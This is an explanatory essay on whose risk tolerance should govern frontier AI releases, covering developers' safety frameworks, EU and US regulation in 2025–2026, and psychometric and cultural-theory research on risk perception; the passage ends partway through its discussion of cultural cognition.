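# Whose risk tolerance should govern AI deployment: what research on risk perception shows

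## What is risk tolerance, and who sets it for AI today?

Risk tolerance is the amount of risk a person or organisation is willing to bear, or to impose on others, in return for a given benefit. Engineers and regulators have worked with the idea for decades in aviation, nuclear power and medicine. It became part of AI policy when companies building the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier models, began testing them for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. A company that finds such an ability has to decide whether to deploy the model anyway (make it available to the public, selected customers or its own staff), and most of the people a bad decision would harm have no part in making it.

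Arguments about AI often confuse risk tolerance with risk estimates, risk perception and acceptable risk. A risk estimate is a judgment of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, and evidence can show it to be wrong. Further tests of a model can't settle a disagreement about tolerance, because two people can agree that the model has a one in a thousand chance of causing a disaster and still disagree about whether that is too much. Risk perception is how risky something seems to a person. It depends on more than expected deaths, including such things as how new the danger is and how little control the person has over it. Acceptable risk is the risk that comes with whichever option a decision-maker judges best overall. It depends on the other options, so it can change while the technology stays the same.

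Specialists use "tolerance" in different senses. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) define it as the total risk that society is willing to accept from AI systems, but they ask each developer to set one. A developer's limit may differ from society's, and much of the dispute over AI releases stems from that difference.

### One release, five opinions

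Suppose a company wants to release a model for one year, and the only serious danger is an accident that would kill 1,000 people. Ana puts the chance of the accident at 1 in 1,000, which makes one expected death. She thinks the benefits, mostly faster research and office work, are worth as much as saving 20 lives. Because the victims would not have chosen the risk, she requires benefits worth at least ten lives for every expected death. The benefits are twice that, so she supports the release, but four other people oppose it.

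| | Chance of the accident | Expected deaths | Benefit demanded per expected death (in lives) | Benefit needed (in lives) | Benefit as this person values it (in lives) | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 20 | Yes |
| Ben | 1 in 100 | 10 | 10 | 100 | 20 | No |
| Carla | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 50 | 50 | 20 | No |
| Dev | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 5 | No |
| Eve | 5.9 in 1,000 | 5.9 | 10 | 59 | 20 | No |

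Ben disagrees with Ana only because he estimates a higher risk, so better testing might lead them to agree. Carla accepts all of Ana's facts but tolerates less risk, so more testing won't change her mind unless it shows that the chance is 1 in 2,500 or less. Dev thinks faster office work is worth little, but he might accept a model with the same risk if it did more for medicine.

Eve distrusts the company. She accepts Ana's figure while the safeguards stay on, but she sees a one in ten chance that the company will drop them to keep up with a rival, and in that case she puts the chance of the accident at 1 in 20. Her overall figure is therefore 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.0059. She would side with Ana if an outside inspector had the power to keep the safeguards on. This calculation covers only part of what people mean by distrust, though. Someone may believe that a private company has no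 right to impose this risk, however low the probability, and the table doesn't include that objection.

A poll of these five would show four against release and one in favour, but not that they need four different remedies.

A risk can be within someone's tolerance and still be unacceptable to them if a better option exists. Suppose the company could wait three months and use the time to build better safeguards. The year's benefit would fall from 20 lives to 15, and the chance of the accident would fall to 1 in 5,000, or 0.2 expected deaths. At Ana's rate of ten to one, releasing now leaves a surplus of 10 (20 minus 10), while waiting leaves 13 (15 minus 2). Ana would tolerate an immediate release if the only alternative were no release, but the option of waiting makes the risk of releasing now unacceptable to her.

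### How a release decision runs

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the sequence that risk management standards in other industries share, which consists of planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. For a frontier model, much of this work can come before training ends. Campos and colleagues propose that a developer first set its risk tolerance, then model how harm could occur and break each path to harm into measurable steps. In their example, a survey asks cybersecurity experts which task a model would have to manage before it raised a criminal group's chance of getting malicious software into a large listed company by ten percentage points. That task is then used to test the model.

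Next, the developer's staff, and sometimes outsiders, run the prepared tests and also probe the model without a script for dangers not on the list. They have to try hard to draw out what the model can do, because a half-hearted attempt can make a dangerous model look safe.

The developer then compares the results with a threshold fixed in advance. Campos and colleagues call the measurement a key risk indicator and pair it with a key control indicator, which measures how well the safeguards work. If the model scores above the threshold, the safeguards must reach a certain level. Safeguards include filters on the model's inputs and outputs, monitoring for misuse, limiting access to vetted users, and security against theft of the model.

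Once safeguards are in place, somebody has to judge the residual risk, the risk that remains. Older safety-critical industries compare it with a fixed criterion. Many AI developers instead look at marginal risk, the difference their release makes relative to some baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found that these baselines vary widely: human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's previous model, or a competitor's model. A moving baseline is a weakness because, if every company compares itself with the last model another company released, each step can look small while the total risk keeps rising, and no company's assessment will show the rise.

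Finally, the developer decides whether to release the model, release it to fewer people, delay it while engineers improve the safeguards, or stop. Risk managers in other fields use formal methods for this choice, such as cost-benefit analysis and stress-testing each option against many possible futures. Ziosi and colleagues consider the suitability of these methods for frontier AI largely untested, so developers still rely more on judgment than on formal methods.

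### Two kinds of threshold

The word "threshold" has two meanings in these debates. One is a risk threshold, which is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, requires that failures which would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flight by one plane. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

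A capability threshold is a limit defined by what a model can do. Once a model passes it, the developer must add safeguards or halt. One of OpenAI's thresholds covers models that speed up AI research. The company would cross it if it could achieve a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. This definition is fairly exact, but it doesn't specify a harm or a probability.

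Nearly all AI developers use capability thresholds as a stand-in for risk, because a company can test what a model does far more easily than it can estimate how often people will use it to do damage. (Whether anyone can estimate AI risks well enough to set numerical risk thresholds is disputed.) But capability tests miss some of the factors that determine risk. The same model is more dangerous when attackers are more skilled, when it costs less to run or when anyone can download it, yet its test scores stay the same. Some harms, such as damage to fundamental rights, may never show up in a capability test.

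### What the companies have committed to

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading AI developers promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks, documents that describe how they will manage catastrophic risks. Twelve of them have done so. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve against 65 criteria taken from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, OpenAI scored 33, and Cohere came last with 8. The median was 18 per cent.

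Scores for risk tolerance were lower still. Meta led with 22 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 16 and xAI with 13, and almost every other company scored below 10. Most of the frameworks still describe, at least in part, the kind of outcome the company wants to prevent. Meta lists catastrophic outcomes for each area of risk. For misuse, xAI gives a figure of more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

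None of the twelve gives a probability. A company that commits to preventing a thousand deaths has told the public which disaster it has in mind, but not how large a chance of that disaster it will accept, which is what Ana and Carla were arguing over. No company described how it arrived at its limits, and nearly all scored zero for seeking outside guidance or public input on them.

Campos and colleagues argue that an AI company implicitly sets a risk tolerance when it chooses its safeguards, though in a form that most outsiders cannot read. Their argument rests on "if-then" pairs, in which reaching a capability threshold triggers a required safeguard. Tolerance, threshold and safeguard depend on one another, so fixing any two fixes the third. If a company sets its threshold at the point where a model without safeguards would have a 5 per cent chance each year of enabling a devastating cyberattack,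 and requires safeguards that cut that chance by nine-tenths, it accepts a 0.5 per cent chance each year, even if no one there has calculated it.

Outsiders cannot work out the missing numbers. Stelling and colleagues found no company that stated a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as the maximum share of attempts to bypass them that it would allow to succeed. Many thresholds depended on undefined phrases like "meaningful uplift", which left unclear how much help to a wrongdoer counts as meaningful. OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks also let each company take its competitors' conduct into account, so the risk each would tolerate depended partly on its least careful competitor. Anthropic's allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer had already released something as dangerous without equivalent protection, on the ground that its own contribution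 to the risk would then be small.

These scores have limits. Most of the people who did the scoring work at SaferAI, which also produced the framework by Campos and colleagues that they used as the standard, and which helped write the framework of G42, the third-ranked company. They call their standard aspirational. They read only the published frameworks, so the scores reflect what companies wrote down, which may be better or worse than what they do. I would not rely on the ranking. The absence of any stated probability is a much more reliable finding, because anyone can check it by reading the documents.

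Frameworks also change quickly. Anthropic replaced the version that Stelling and colleagues scored with a third version in February 2026, so its score of 34 per cent applies to the old one. Revisions can also loosen limits. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version, published in August 2025, left them out. A month earlier, the company had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cybersecurity tests.

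California's SB-53 now gives these documents some legal force. It requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks, which must also cover models used only internally, and developers can be fined up to $1 million each time they violate their own framework. It is still unclear what would count as a violation. The statute holds a company to what it has written, so a company that has not written down a risk tolerance can hardly be penalized for exceeding one.

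### The European Union: "acceptable", by whose judgment?

The EU's AI Act goes further and makes acceptability a legal test for "high-risk" systems, which include AI for hiring, education, essential services and policing. The European Commission's 2021 proposal required providers of these systems to reduce the residual risk until it could be judged "acceptable", and to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible" through design.

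Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) criticize that wording in detail in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*. They point out that a developer can always take one more precaution, so a duty to reduce risk as far as possible has no natural end. Their evidence comes from medical devices, where the Commission had objected in 2010 to letting manufacturers weigh the cost of a precaution against its benefit. The bodies that certify devices complained that they no longer knew where risk reduction could stop. Some consultants advised their clients to go on weighing costs but keep the analysis in a separate document, so a rule that sounded strict led companies to hide how much risk they were accepting.

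Fraser and Bello y Villarino argue that, in practice, such a rule requires no more than the "state of the art", which tends to mean whatever good companies in the industry currently do. Technical standards bodies, whose members come mostly from industry and have little experience of human rights, write those practices into standards. Industry practice can also change for reasons unrelated to safety. Fraser and Bello y Villarino cite Google's announcement, made when it feared losing ground to OpenAI, that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it was willing to take.

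They would prefer a reasonableness test like the one courts use in negligence cases, which considers how likely and severe the harm is, what precautions cost, and how much they reduce the product's usefulness. They suggest favouring safety by adopting a British rule, "as low as reasonably practicable", under which a company may skip a precaution only if its burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk. They acknowledge that a company weighing costs against other people's safety has a motive to favour itself, so they want regulators and affected groups to take part in the judgment. Without that, I think their proposal would make the reasoning easier to inspect but leave the decision with the company.

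The Act as adopted in 2024 keeps the test of acceptability, now in Article 9(5), and requires risk reduction "as far as technically feasible", which is close to the wording the European Parliament wanted. It sets no figure for acceptable residual risk. The test does not bind anyone yet, because an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

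Frontier models come under a separate part of the Act, which covers general-purpose AI that poses "systemic" risks. Their developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which commits them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. Signatories must also state in advance what systemic risk they will accept, but they decide this themselves and the AI Office reviews it afterwards. European law has thus made developers state their risk tolerance more fully while still letting them choose it.

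Before the Act passed, law professor Margot Kaminski argued in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023) that risk regulation usually assumes people will adopt the technology and that the task is to fix it. Kaminski also argued that it can pass off policy decisions as technical ones. The word "acceptable" in a product rule, for example, looks like something for an engineer to measure, but defining it means deciding how much danger the public will live with.

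### The United States: voluntary on paper

American policy changed fast in 2026. In April, Anthropic announced that a new model, Mythos, had exceptional hacking abilities. On 2 June, President Trump signed an order on advanced AI, *Executive Order 14409* (2026). It directs agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models are "covered". Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The 30-day period ends with that early release, though many summaries give the public release as the end point. The order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

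Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable, another Anthropic model, and the public lost access to them until 1 July. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners. OpenAI added that such a process should not become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

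Adam Conner, of a Washington think tank, argued in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that this amounts to licensing. In his view, no single step creates a licence, but a company that has watched a rival lose its product overnight will not treat the next request as optional. Conner (2026) returned to the subject in *The Many Open Questions*, published by the legal journal Lawfare in October, so the two articles count as one person's opinion. In June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already called the order a de facto regime of involuntary preapproval.

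The opposing case rests on the order's text. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a voluntary scheme that stops short of licensing, and its analysts worry instead that major developers might decline to take part and leave gaps. A writer at Just Security, a law and policy journal, adds that the president could not lawfully have created a licence without authority from Congress, and expects courts would quickly block an attempt.

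I find Conner more persuasive about what happened, but his opponents more persuasive about the law. OpenAI did wait for the government's agreement before its broad launch, although no statute required it to. The pressure came from export controls, which don't depend on the order, so the order's disclaimer didn't protect Anthropic. But two episodes in one month are weak evidence of a system, and a developer that refused and went to court might win.

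The American government now holds part of the decision, and its risk tolerance is even harder to determine than the companies'. The order sets a capability threshold that covers only cyber capabilities, and the test for it is secret. Officials finished the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In November the administration declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. A developer can lose a flagship product "under criteria the public has never seen", in the words of the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Carla could not find out whether the government's tolerance is closer to hers or to Ana's.

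The independence of the government's own experts is also in doubt. The Commerce Department's centre for AI standards and safety is formally an independent division, but *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by PBS News, reported in November that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. That matters more than another round of tests to someone like Eve, whose objection is about who is in charge.

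Congress may take over setting the risk tolerance for AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals under consideration in early December: the MONITOR Act, a revised FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. MONITOR goes furthest because it would bar developers from releasing advanced models without approval, which would write the administration's current practice into law. The White House, meanwhile, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

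## Why do some technologies frighten people more than their death tolls would suggest?

Company frameworks and safety regulations mostly set limits in terms of deaths, money or what a model can do, but the public also judges a technology by other things. Cars kill far more people each year than nuclear power does, yet people often see nuclear power as more dangerous. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied such gaps by asking people to rate many hazards on many scales and looking for patterns in the ratings. This approach, called the psychometric paradigm, began as a reply to an engineer who thought he could find out how much risk people accept without asking them.

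### Reading tolerance from behaviour

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), Chauncey Starr tried to infer from the risks society already runs how much risk it accepts, a method known as revealed preference. He assumed that, through trial, error and correction, a society reaches an acceptable balance between a technology's benefits and the deaths it causes. Starr compared the death rates of several activities with estimates of their monetary benefits, and concluded that the public accepts voluntary risks, such as skiing, roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. He also concluded that the accepted risk rises with about the cube of the benefit, so doubling the benefit would make people accept about eight times the risk.

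Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, refitted Starr's data and got different results. Starr's curve for involuntary risks rested on four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Natural hazards have no benefit, so he placed that point arbitrarily. Without it, involuntary risk rose with roughly the sixth power of benefit, while voluntary risk rose with the power of 1.8. The two refitted curves cross, so the ratio between voluntary and involuntary risk depends on the level of benefit. Otway and Cohen therefore called any single figure speculative. Starr's benefit estimates were also uncertain. He valued electricity at about $1,000 per person by estimating how much national income would be lost without it, but the utilities' own output suggested no more than $100.

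The main objection is that behaviour shows what people put up with, given what they knew and what else they could afford. Better data would not answer it. Otway and Cohen point out that accident records show actual risks, not the risks people believed they were taking. An employee who uses an AI model because the job requires it hasn't shown that they find its risks acceptable.

### Asking people instead

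In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues put the question to 76 people in Oregon, recruited through the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation. Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the procedure in 2013 with 75 Americans recruited online, so their 2016 paper, *What makes risk acceptable?*, describes it in detail.

Participants rated 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles and food colouring to handguns and nuclear power. Some rated only risk, which the instructions defined as the risk of dying, and the others rated only benefit, without subtracting any harm. They ranked the items, gave the lowest a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion.

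Everyone then said whether each item's current risk was too high, acceptable or lower than it needed to be, and by what factor it should change. The instructions described an acceptable level as one where more safety would not be worth its cost, though participants had no figures for that cost. Dividing an item's risk score by the factor gives its acceptable level. In 2013, for example, the people who judged risk gave motor vehicles a score of 50 and wanted them 7.9 times safer, so the acceptable level was 6.3.

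In 1978, participants judged the risk too high in half of cases and acceptable in 40 per cent, and said it could be higher in the other 10 per cent. They did not think society had found the right balance, which counts against Starr's premise. The level of risk they found acceptable was higher for more beneficial activities, which gives him some support, but the correlations were weak (0.42 in one group and 0.31 in the other, where 1 would be a perfect match).

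By 2013 the order of the 30 risks had barely changed, but participants judged only 26 per cent of them too high and 66 per cent acceptable. The link between benefit and acceptable risk had disappeared. So had the 1978 finding that people most wanted to reduce the risks they saw as greatest. Handguns received the highest risk score in 2013, 77, yet the average participant asked for almost no reduction. That average can hide differences between people who want far more safety and people who want less. Still, the result suggests that high perceived risk does not necessarily mean low tolerance for it.

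### From nine scales to two factors

Both groups also rated each item from 1 to 7 on nine qualities, such as how new the risk was and how much a person could do to avoid it. Many of these ratings rise and fall together, so researchers condense them using factor analysis. They average each rating over all participants, which gives a table of 30 hazards by nine scales, and calculate the correlation between every pair of scales. They then find the weighted combination of scales that explains the most variation, followed by a second combination, uncorrelated with the first, that explains the most of what remains. Each combination is called a factor, and a scale's correlation with a factor is called its loading. The average of a factor's nine squared loadings is the share of the variation it explains.

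Fox-Glassman and Weber found that two factors were enough. They explained 47 and 37 per cent of the variation, and a third would have added only 6 per cent. The table shows the factor loadings and the average ratings of nuclear power and X-rays. The scales for control and newness are reversed here so that a higher rating always means more of the quality named.

| Quality of the risk | Loading on unknown risk | Loading on dread risk | Nuclear power (1–7) | X-rays (1–7) |
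|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown to those exposed | 0.98 | 0.03 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| New | 0.88 | 0.31 | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| Unknown to science | 0.85 | −0.10 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| Delayed | 0.83 | −0.18 | 4.4 | 5.7 |
| Involuntary | 0.64 | 0.65 | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| Dreaded at gut level | −0.20 | 0.90 | 5.3 | 2.5 |
| Uncontrollable | 0.34 | 0.88 | 5.8 | 4.5 |
| Catastrophic | −0.18 | 0.85 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| Likely to be fatal | −0.70 | 0.67 | 5.7 | 3.2 |

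Nuclear power and X-rays both involve radiation, and participants thought the public understood the two about equally well. But they rated nuclear power far higher on dread, catastrophe and fatality, and gave it a risk score of 64 against 20 for X-rays. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, suggest that nuclear power's association with nuclear weapons may account for the difference.

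In 1978, catastrophe and gut-level dread were slightly more strongly associated with the factor that included novelty and ignorance than with the one dominated by fatality. Later studies produced the standard factors, dread risk and unknown risk, which Slovic described in *Perception of risk* (1987). Dread risk also includes an unfair distribution of risks and benefits, and unknown risk includes harms that people cannot observe.

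Dread predicts what people fear better than the unknown factor does. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein report in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* that the higher a hazard scores on dread, the riskier lay people think it is and the more strictly they want governments to regulate it. In 2013, once dread was taken into account, participants gave *lower* risk scores to hazards that ranked high on the unknown factor, because many of the risks they rated highest, such as smoking and handguns, are familiar.

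Unfamiliarity matters more after an accident. Slovic and colleagues asked 78 students to imagine, for each of 30 hazards, an accident that killed one or two people, and to rate how strongly it would warn of worse to come. A crash caused by a badly designed steering system is a warning about every car of that model, unlike a bus skidding on ice, which reveals nothing new about buses. The ratings correlated 0.58 with dread, 0.71 with the unknown factor, and 0.92 with the two combined. A small accident with a dreaded and poorly understood technology can therefore cause a reaction out of proportion to its casualties. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues tried to explain this process with a general framework in *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988).

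### First for the public, twentieth for the experts

The best-known comparison of lay people and experts appeared in 1979, in *Rating the Risks*, also by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein. They had the same 30 items ranked by 40 League members, 30 students, 25 members of a business and professional club, and 15 people who worked in risk assessment. League members and students put nuclear power first. The club members put it eighth and the experts twentieth. The experts' scores followed annual deaths closely, with a correlation of 0.92, while for the lay groups it lay between 0.50 and 0.62. Fifteen experts are a small sample, and they were not specialists in each of the 30 hazards. (Whether experts judge risk more accurately is a separate question.)

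One possible explanation is that lay people don't know how many deaths each hazard causes. Slovic and colleagues found that people overestimate rare, dramatic causes of death and underestimate common, quiet ones. Participants thought homicide killed about as many Americans as stroke, but stroke killed 11 times as many. Two American newspapers showed a similar slant, publishing about three times as many articles on homicide as on deaths from disease. The researchers could not tell whether the coverage had shaped readers' beliefs or followed them.

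But ignorance can't be the whole explanation. Slovic and colleagues report that lay people's estimates of annual deaths are fairly similar to the technical estimates, but that their ratings of "risk" differ from their own estimates. So they are taking something besides the number of deaths into account when they rate risk.

*Rating the Risks* attributes much or all of the gap between nuclear power's perceived risk and its death toll to people's expectation of a single disaster. Asked how many people nuclear power would kill in an exceptionally bad year, almost 40 per cent of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. The US government's study of reactor safety had estimated that the worst credible accident would kill 3,300 people immediately and had about a one in two million chance of happening in any year. So the dispute over nuclear power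 was largely about risk estimates, like Ben and Ana's over the chance of an AI accident, even though it looked like a dispute about values. However, a review committee later concluded that the government study had understated the uncertainty in its estimates.

### Why useful things seem safer

Ali Alhakami and Slovic reported in 1994 that the less benefit people see in a technology, the more risk they tend to see in it. In practice, risk and benefit often rise together, because people tend to abandon dangerous things that bring them little benefit.

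The usual explanation is the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge both the risks and the benefits of a thing by their overall good or bad feeling about it. Melissa Finucane and colleagues tested this in 2000. People should rely more on a shortcut when they have little time to think, and the inverse relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit did grow stronger when students had to answer quickly. In another experiment, the researchers told people about only the risks or only the benefits of a technology, for instance that nuclear power had large benefits. Many then lowered their ratings of its risk as well, although they had learned nothing about its safety.

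Neither the 1978 study nor the 2013 repeat found a significant link between the average risk and benefit scores of the 30 items. In both studies, each person scored only risk or only benefit, so a person's general liking for a technology could not affect both scores. Gregory and Mendelsohn (1993), in *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits*, reanalysed average ratings of 84 products, technologies and activities that Slovic's group had collected from 175 people. Holding other qualities constant, they found that items that brought more pleasure or economic benefit had lower risk ratings. They concluded that such ratings are partly "net" judgments of whether a thing leaves people better or worse off.

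This makes any poll about AI harder to interpret. A respondent who calls AI very risky may mean that it is likely to cause harm, or may see little use in it, as Dev did. Making AI safer addresses the first concern but may do little about the second.

### Where AI would fall

The 30 items rated in 1978 did not include AI, and Fox-Glassman and Weber reused the list, so neither study places AI on the two factors. Philipp Brauner and colleagues asked people to rate statements about AI for overall risk and benefit, but not for dread or voluntariness. AI's position on most of the features below therefore has to be inferred from the wording of the scales, and a survey could show that the inference is wrong.

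On the control scale, people judge whether skill or care would let them avoid death or serious injury. Someone who gets medical advice from a chatbot can check it with a doctor, but a hospital patient can do nothing about an AI-assisted attack on the hospital's computers. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that more than half of American adults wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives. This suggests that they feel they lack control, but Pew asked about influence over AI, not about avoiding injury.

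AI's risks also differ in how voluntary they are. Users choose a chatbot, but job applicants rarely choose the software that screens them, and the victims of a catastrophic accident would have had no choice. The 1978 instructions were to pick a rating near the middle when some of a hazard's risks were voluntary and others were not, so a single score for AI would hide the most important difference. Slovic's group split nuclear power into reactor accidents, waste transport and uranium mining and found that this hardly changed the factors, so researchers could divide AI in the same way.

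Studies also disagree about how much voluntariness affects perceived risk. Gregory and Mendelsohn found that its effect disappeared once they accounted for the hazards' other qualities, and they suggest that it stands in for things like fairness and personal benefit. Fox-Glassman and Weber found that risk scores were about 10 points higher for each one-point move towards "involuntary". Their individual results are fragile, though, because they used only 30 hazards to separate the effects of nine overlapping scales, and their analysis also implied that more controllable hazards seem riskier. Starr may have been right that consent matters a great deal, but perhaps it matters more to whether people think anyone is entitled to impose a risk than to how large the risk seems.

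AI would presumably score high on novelty, but that could change. Between 1978 and 2013, nuclear power went from an extreme position on the unknown factor to tenth of the 30 items, yet it still had the highest rating for gut-level dread. If AI followed the same course, people would get used to it but still fear it.

AI most resembles nuclear power in its catastrophic potential. The scale runs from risks that kill people one at a time to risks that kill many at once, and AI developers' own safety frameworks are mainly about the second kind. No rating from the psychometric studies shows whether the public associates AI with such events or with everyday errors and lost jobs.

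The nine original scales did not include fairness, but Slovic's group later asked whether the people exposed to a risk are also the ones who benefit. For a frontier model they often are not, since the developer and its customers gain from a release, while its worst accident could kill people who never used the model. It is uncertain how much this unfairness raises perceived risk. Gregory and Mendelsohn found no clear effect of fairness in their main analysis, and found one only when they grouped the ratings more coarsely.

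### Averages, individuals and missing questions

Most of these results come from group averages, and a pattern in averages may not hold for individuals. Slovic and colleagues checked this with the 95 lay people from their earlier work by comparing individuals' ratings of the same hazard. How risky people thought a hazard was had almost no relation to how voluntary, new or controllable they thought it was. Dread was somewhat more closely related to perceived risk, with a correlation of at least 0.20 for 13 of the 30 hazards. The perceived likelihood of death reached that level for 22.

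They reply that averaging removes the careless errors in individual ratings, and that members of a fairly uniform group may not differ enough for a correlation to show. A study by Gardner and colleagues supports them. The researchers surveyed 367 people chosen for their varied views on nuclear power, including environmentalists and nuclear engineers, and found many of the same relationships among individuals that earlier work had found among hazards.

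The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg argued in 2000 that the psychometric scales explain only about a fifth of the variation in individuals' risk ratings, and that the much higher figures in the literature result from averaging people's ratings. He also questioned whether dread makes people see a risk as large, since seeing a risk as large could just as well cause the dread. He found that including other beliefs, such as the belief that a technology tampers with nature, improved the predictions.

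Defenders of the model can answer that it was built to explain why nuclear power frightens people more than bicycles do, not why one person fears nuclear power more than a neighbour does. The high and low figures can both be correct because they measure different things. Sjöberg's question, why people differ over the same hazard, is more useful for AI releases. Ana and Carla are judging the same AI model, so its position on a chart of hazards cannot explain why they disagree.

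Another criticism is that participants can rate only the qualities researchers choose to ask about. When Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky asked people which hazards were similar, people judged homicide similar to war and terrorism, although its ratings on the usual scales were very different from theirs. Slovic and colleagues reply that judgments of similarity can reflect things that have nothing to do with risk. In one study, people judged nuclear power similar to other ways of generating electricity, perhaps only because they all produce power.

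That reply doesn't help when the questionnaire omits a relevant question. Gregory and Mendelsohn could not test the effect of trust or blame, because the original questionnaire had not covered them. Eve could have filled in all nine scales without revealing that she opposes the release because she distrusts the company. In 1982, the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky objected more broadly that psychometric research concentrates on individual psychology and neglects the social processes that lead a society to fear some dangers and ignore others.

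## Why do people with the same facts disagree about risk?

Douglas and Wildavsky set out the cultural theory of risk in *Risk and Culture* (1982). They argued that people face more dangers than they can worry about, so they have to choose among them, and they tend to choose those that give them a reason to condemn behaviour they already dislike. If the theory is right, a dispute about nuclear power is partly about what kind of society people want, and it can continue after both sides have read the same reports.

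The idea came from Douglas's work as an anthropologist. People in many societies blame sickness or famine on someone who broke a rule, and the belief that rule-breakers endanger everyone helps enforce the rule. Douglas and Wildavsky thought Americans who blamed industry for environmental dangers were doing something similar.

### Grid and group

Douglas described ways of life along two dimensions. "Group" is how much people depend on a collective and act as members of it. "Grid" is how much rank, sex, age or office determines what a person may do. An army regiment is high on both, and a self-employed trader is low on both. A commune where everyone votes on everything is high on group but low on grid. An isolated worker who follows other people's rules is low on group but high on grid.

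The table below is based on Kahan's *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, and its views of nature come from *Navigating the Cultural Maze* (Borozdina, Tumlison and colleagues, 2024).

| Way of life | Group | Grid | View of nature | Typical attitude to risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchist | High | High | Safe if experts and institutions manage it | Fears disorder, and doubts warnings that imply the authorities have failed |
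| Egalitarian | High | Low | Fragile | Fears harm from industry and technology |
| Individualist | Low | Low | Robust | Doubts environmental warnings, which lead to limits on business |
| Fatalist | Low | High | Unpredictable | Sees little point in precautions |

Egalitarians see commerce and industry as sources of unfair inequality, so they readily believe that factories and reactors are dangerous. Individualists value these activities and expect warnings about them to lead to regulation. Hierarchists tend to see environmental warnings as accusations against the people in charge.

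With AI, an egalitarian might worry most about a few companies gaining too much power, a hierarchist about criminals getting hold of a model, and an individualist about officials using safety as an excuse for control. A fatalist might expect the companies to do as they like. These are guesses that would need testing.

### Turning the theory into a questionnaire

Karl Dake, Wildavsky's doctoral student, published the first survey tests of cultural theory in the early 1990s, using answers from residents of San Francisco and Oakland. He measured each way of life on its own scale, so one person could score high as both a hierarchist and an egalitarian. The theory does not clearly predict what such a person will fear.

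Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his colleagues replaced Dake's scales with two. One runs from hierarchy to egalitarianism and stands for grid, with statements such as "We have gone too far in pushing equal rights in this country." The other runs from individualism to communitarianism and stands for group, with statements such as "The government interferes far too much in our everyday lives." Respondents say how strongly they agree with each statement, and their answers give them a single position on each scale. Kahan and his colleagues called this approach cultural cognition.

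Kahan replaces Douglas's fatalists with "hierarchical individualists", such as a rancher who resents outside interference but expects everyone on the ranch to keep to a fixed role. He suspects that fatalism is closer to a personality trait than to a way of life. Dropping the fatalists makes the scales simpler, but it leaves out people who think a danger is serious and have given up on doing anything about it.

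The Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan's research group, tested the scales in telephone interviews with 1,800 Americans. Worldviews predicted how people saw various risks better than gender, race, income, education, personality or political affiliation did. Egalitarian communitarians worried most about climate change, nuclear waste and air pollution, and hierarchical individualists worried least. The order reversed when the group asked about the HPV vaccine, so the scales do not simply separate anxious people from calm ones.

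### How values could change beliefs about facts

Douglas and Wildavsky held that people believe in certain dangers because the belief helps their way of life survive. Many social scientists reject explanations of this kind, because a way of life has no mind and cannot give its members useful beliefs. Kahan responds to this objection by looking for psychological causes in individuals.

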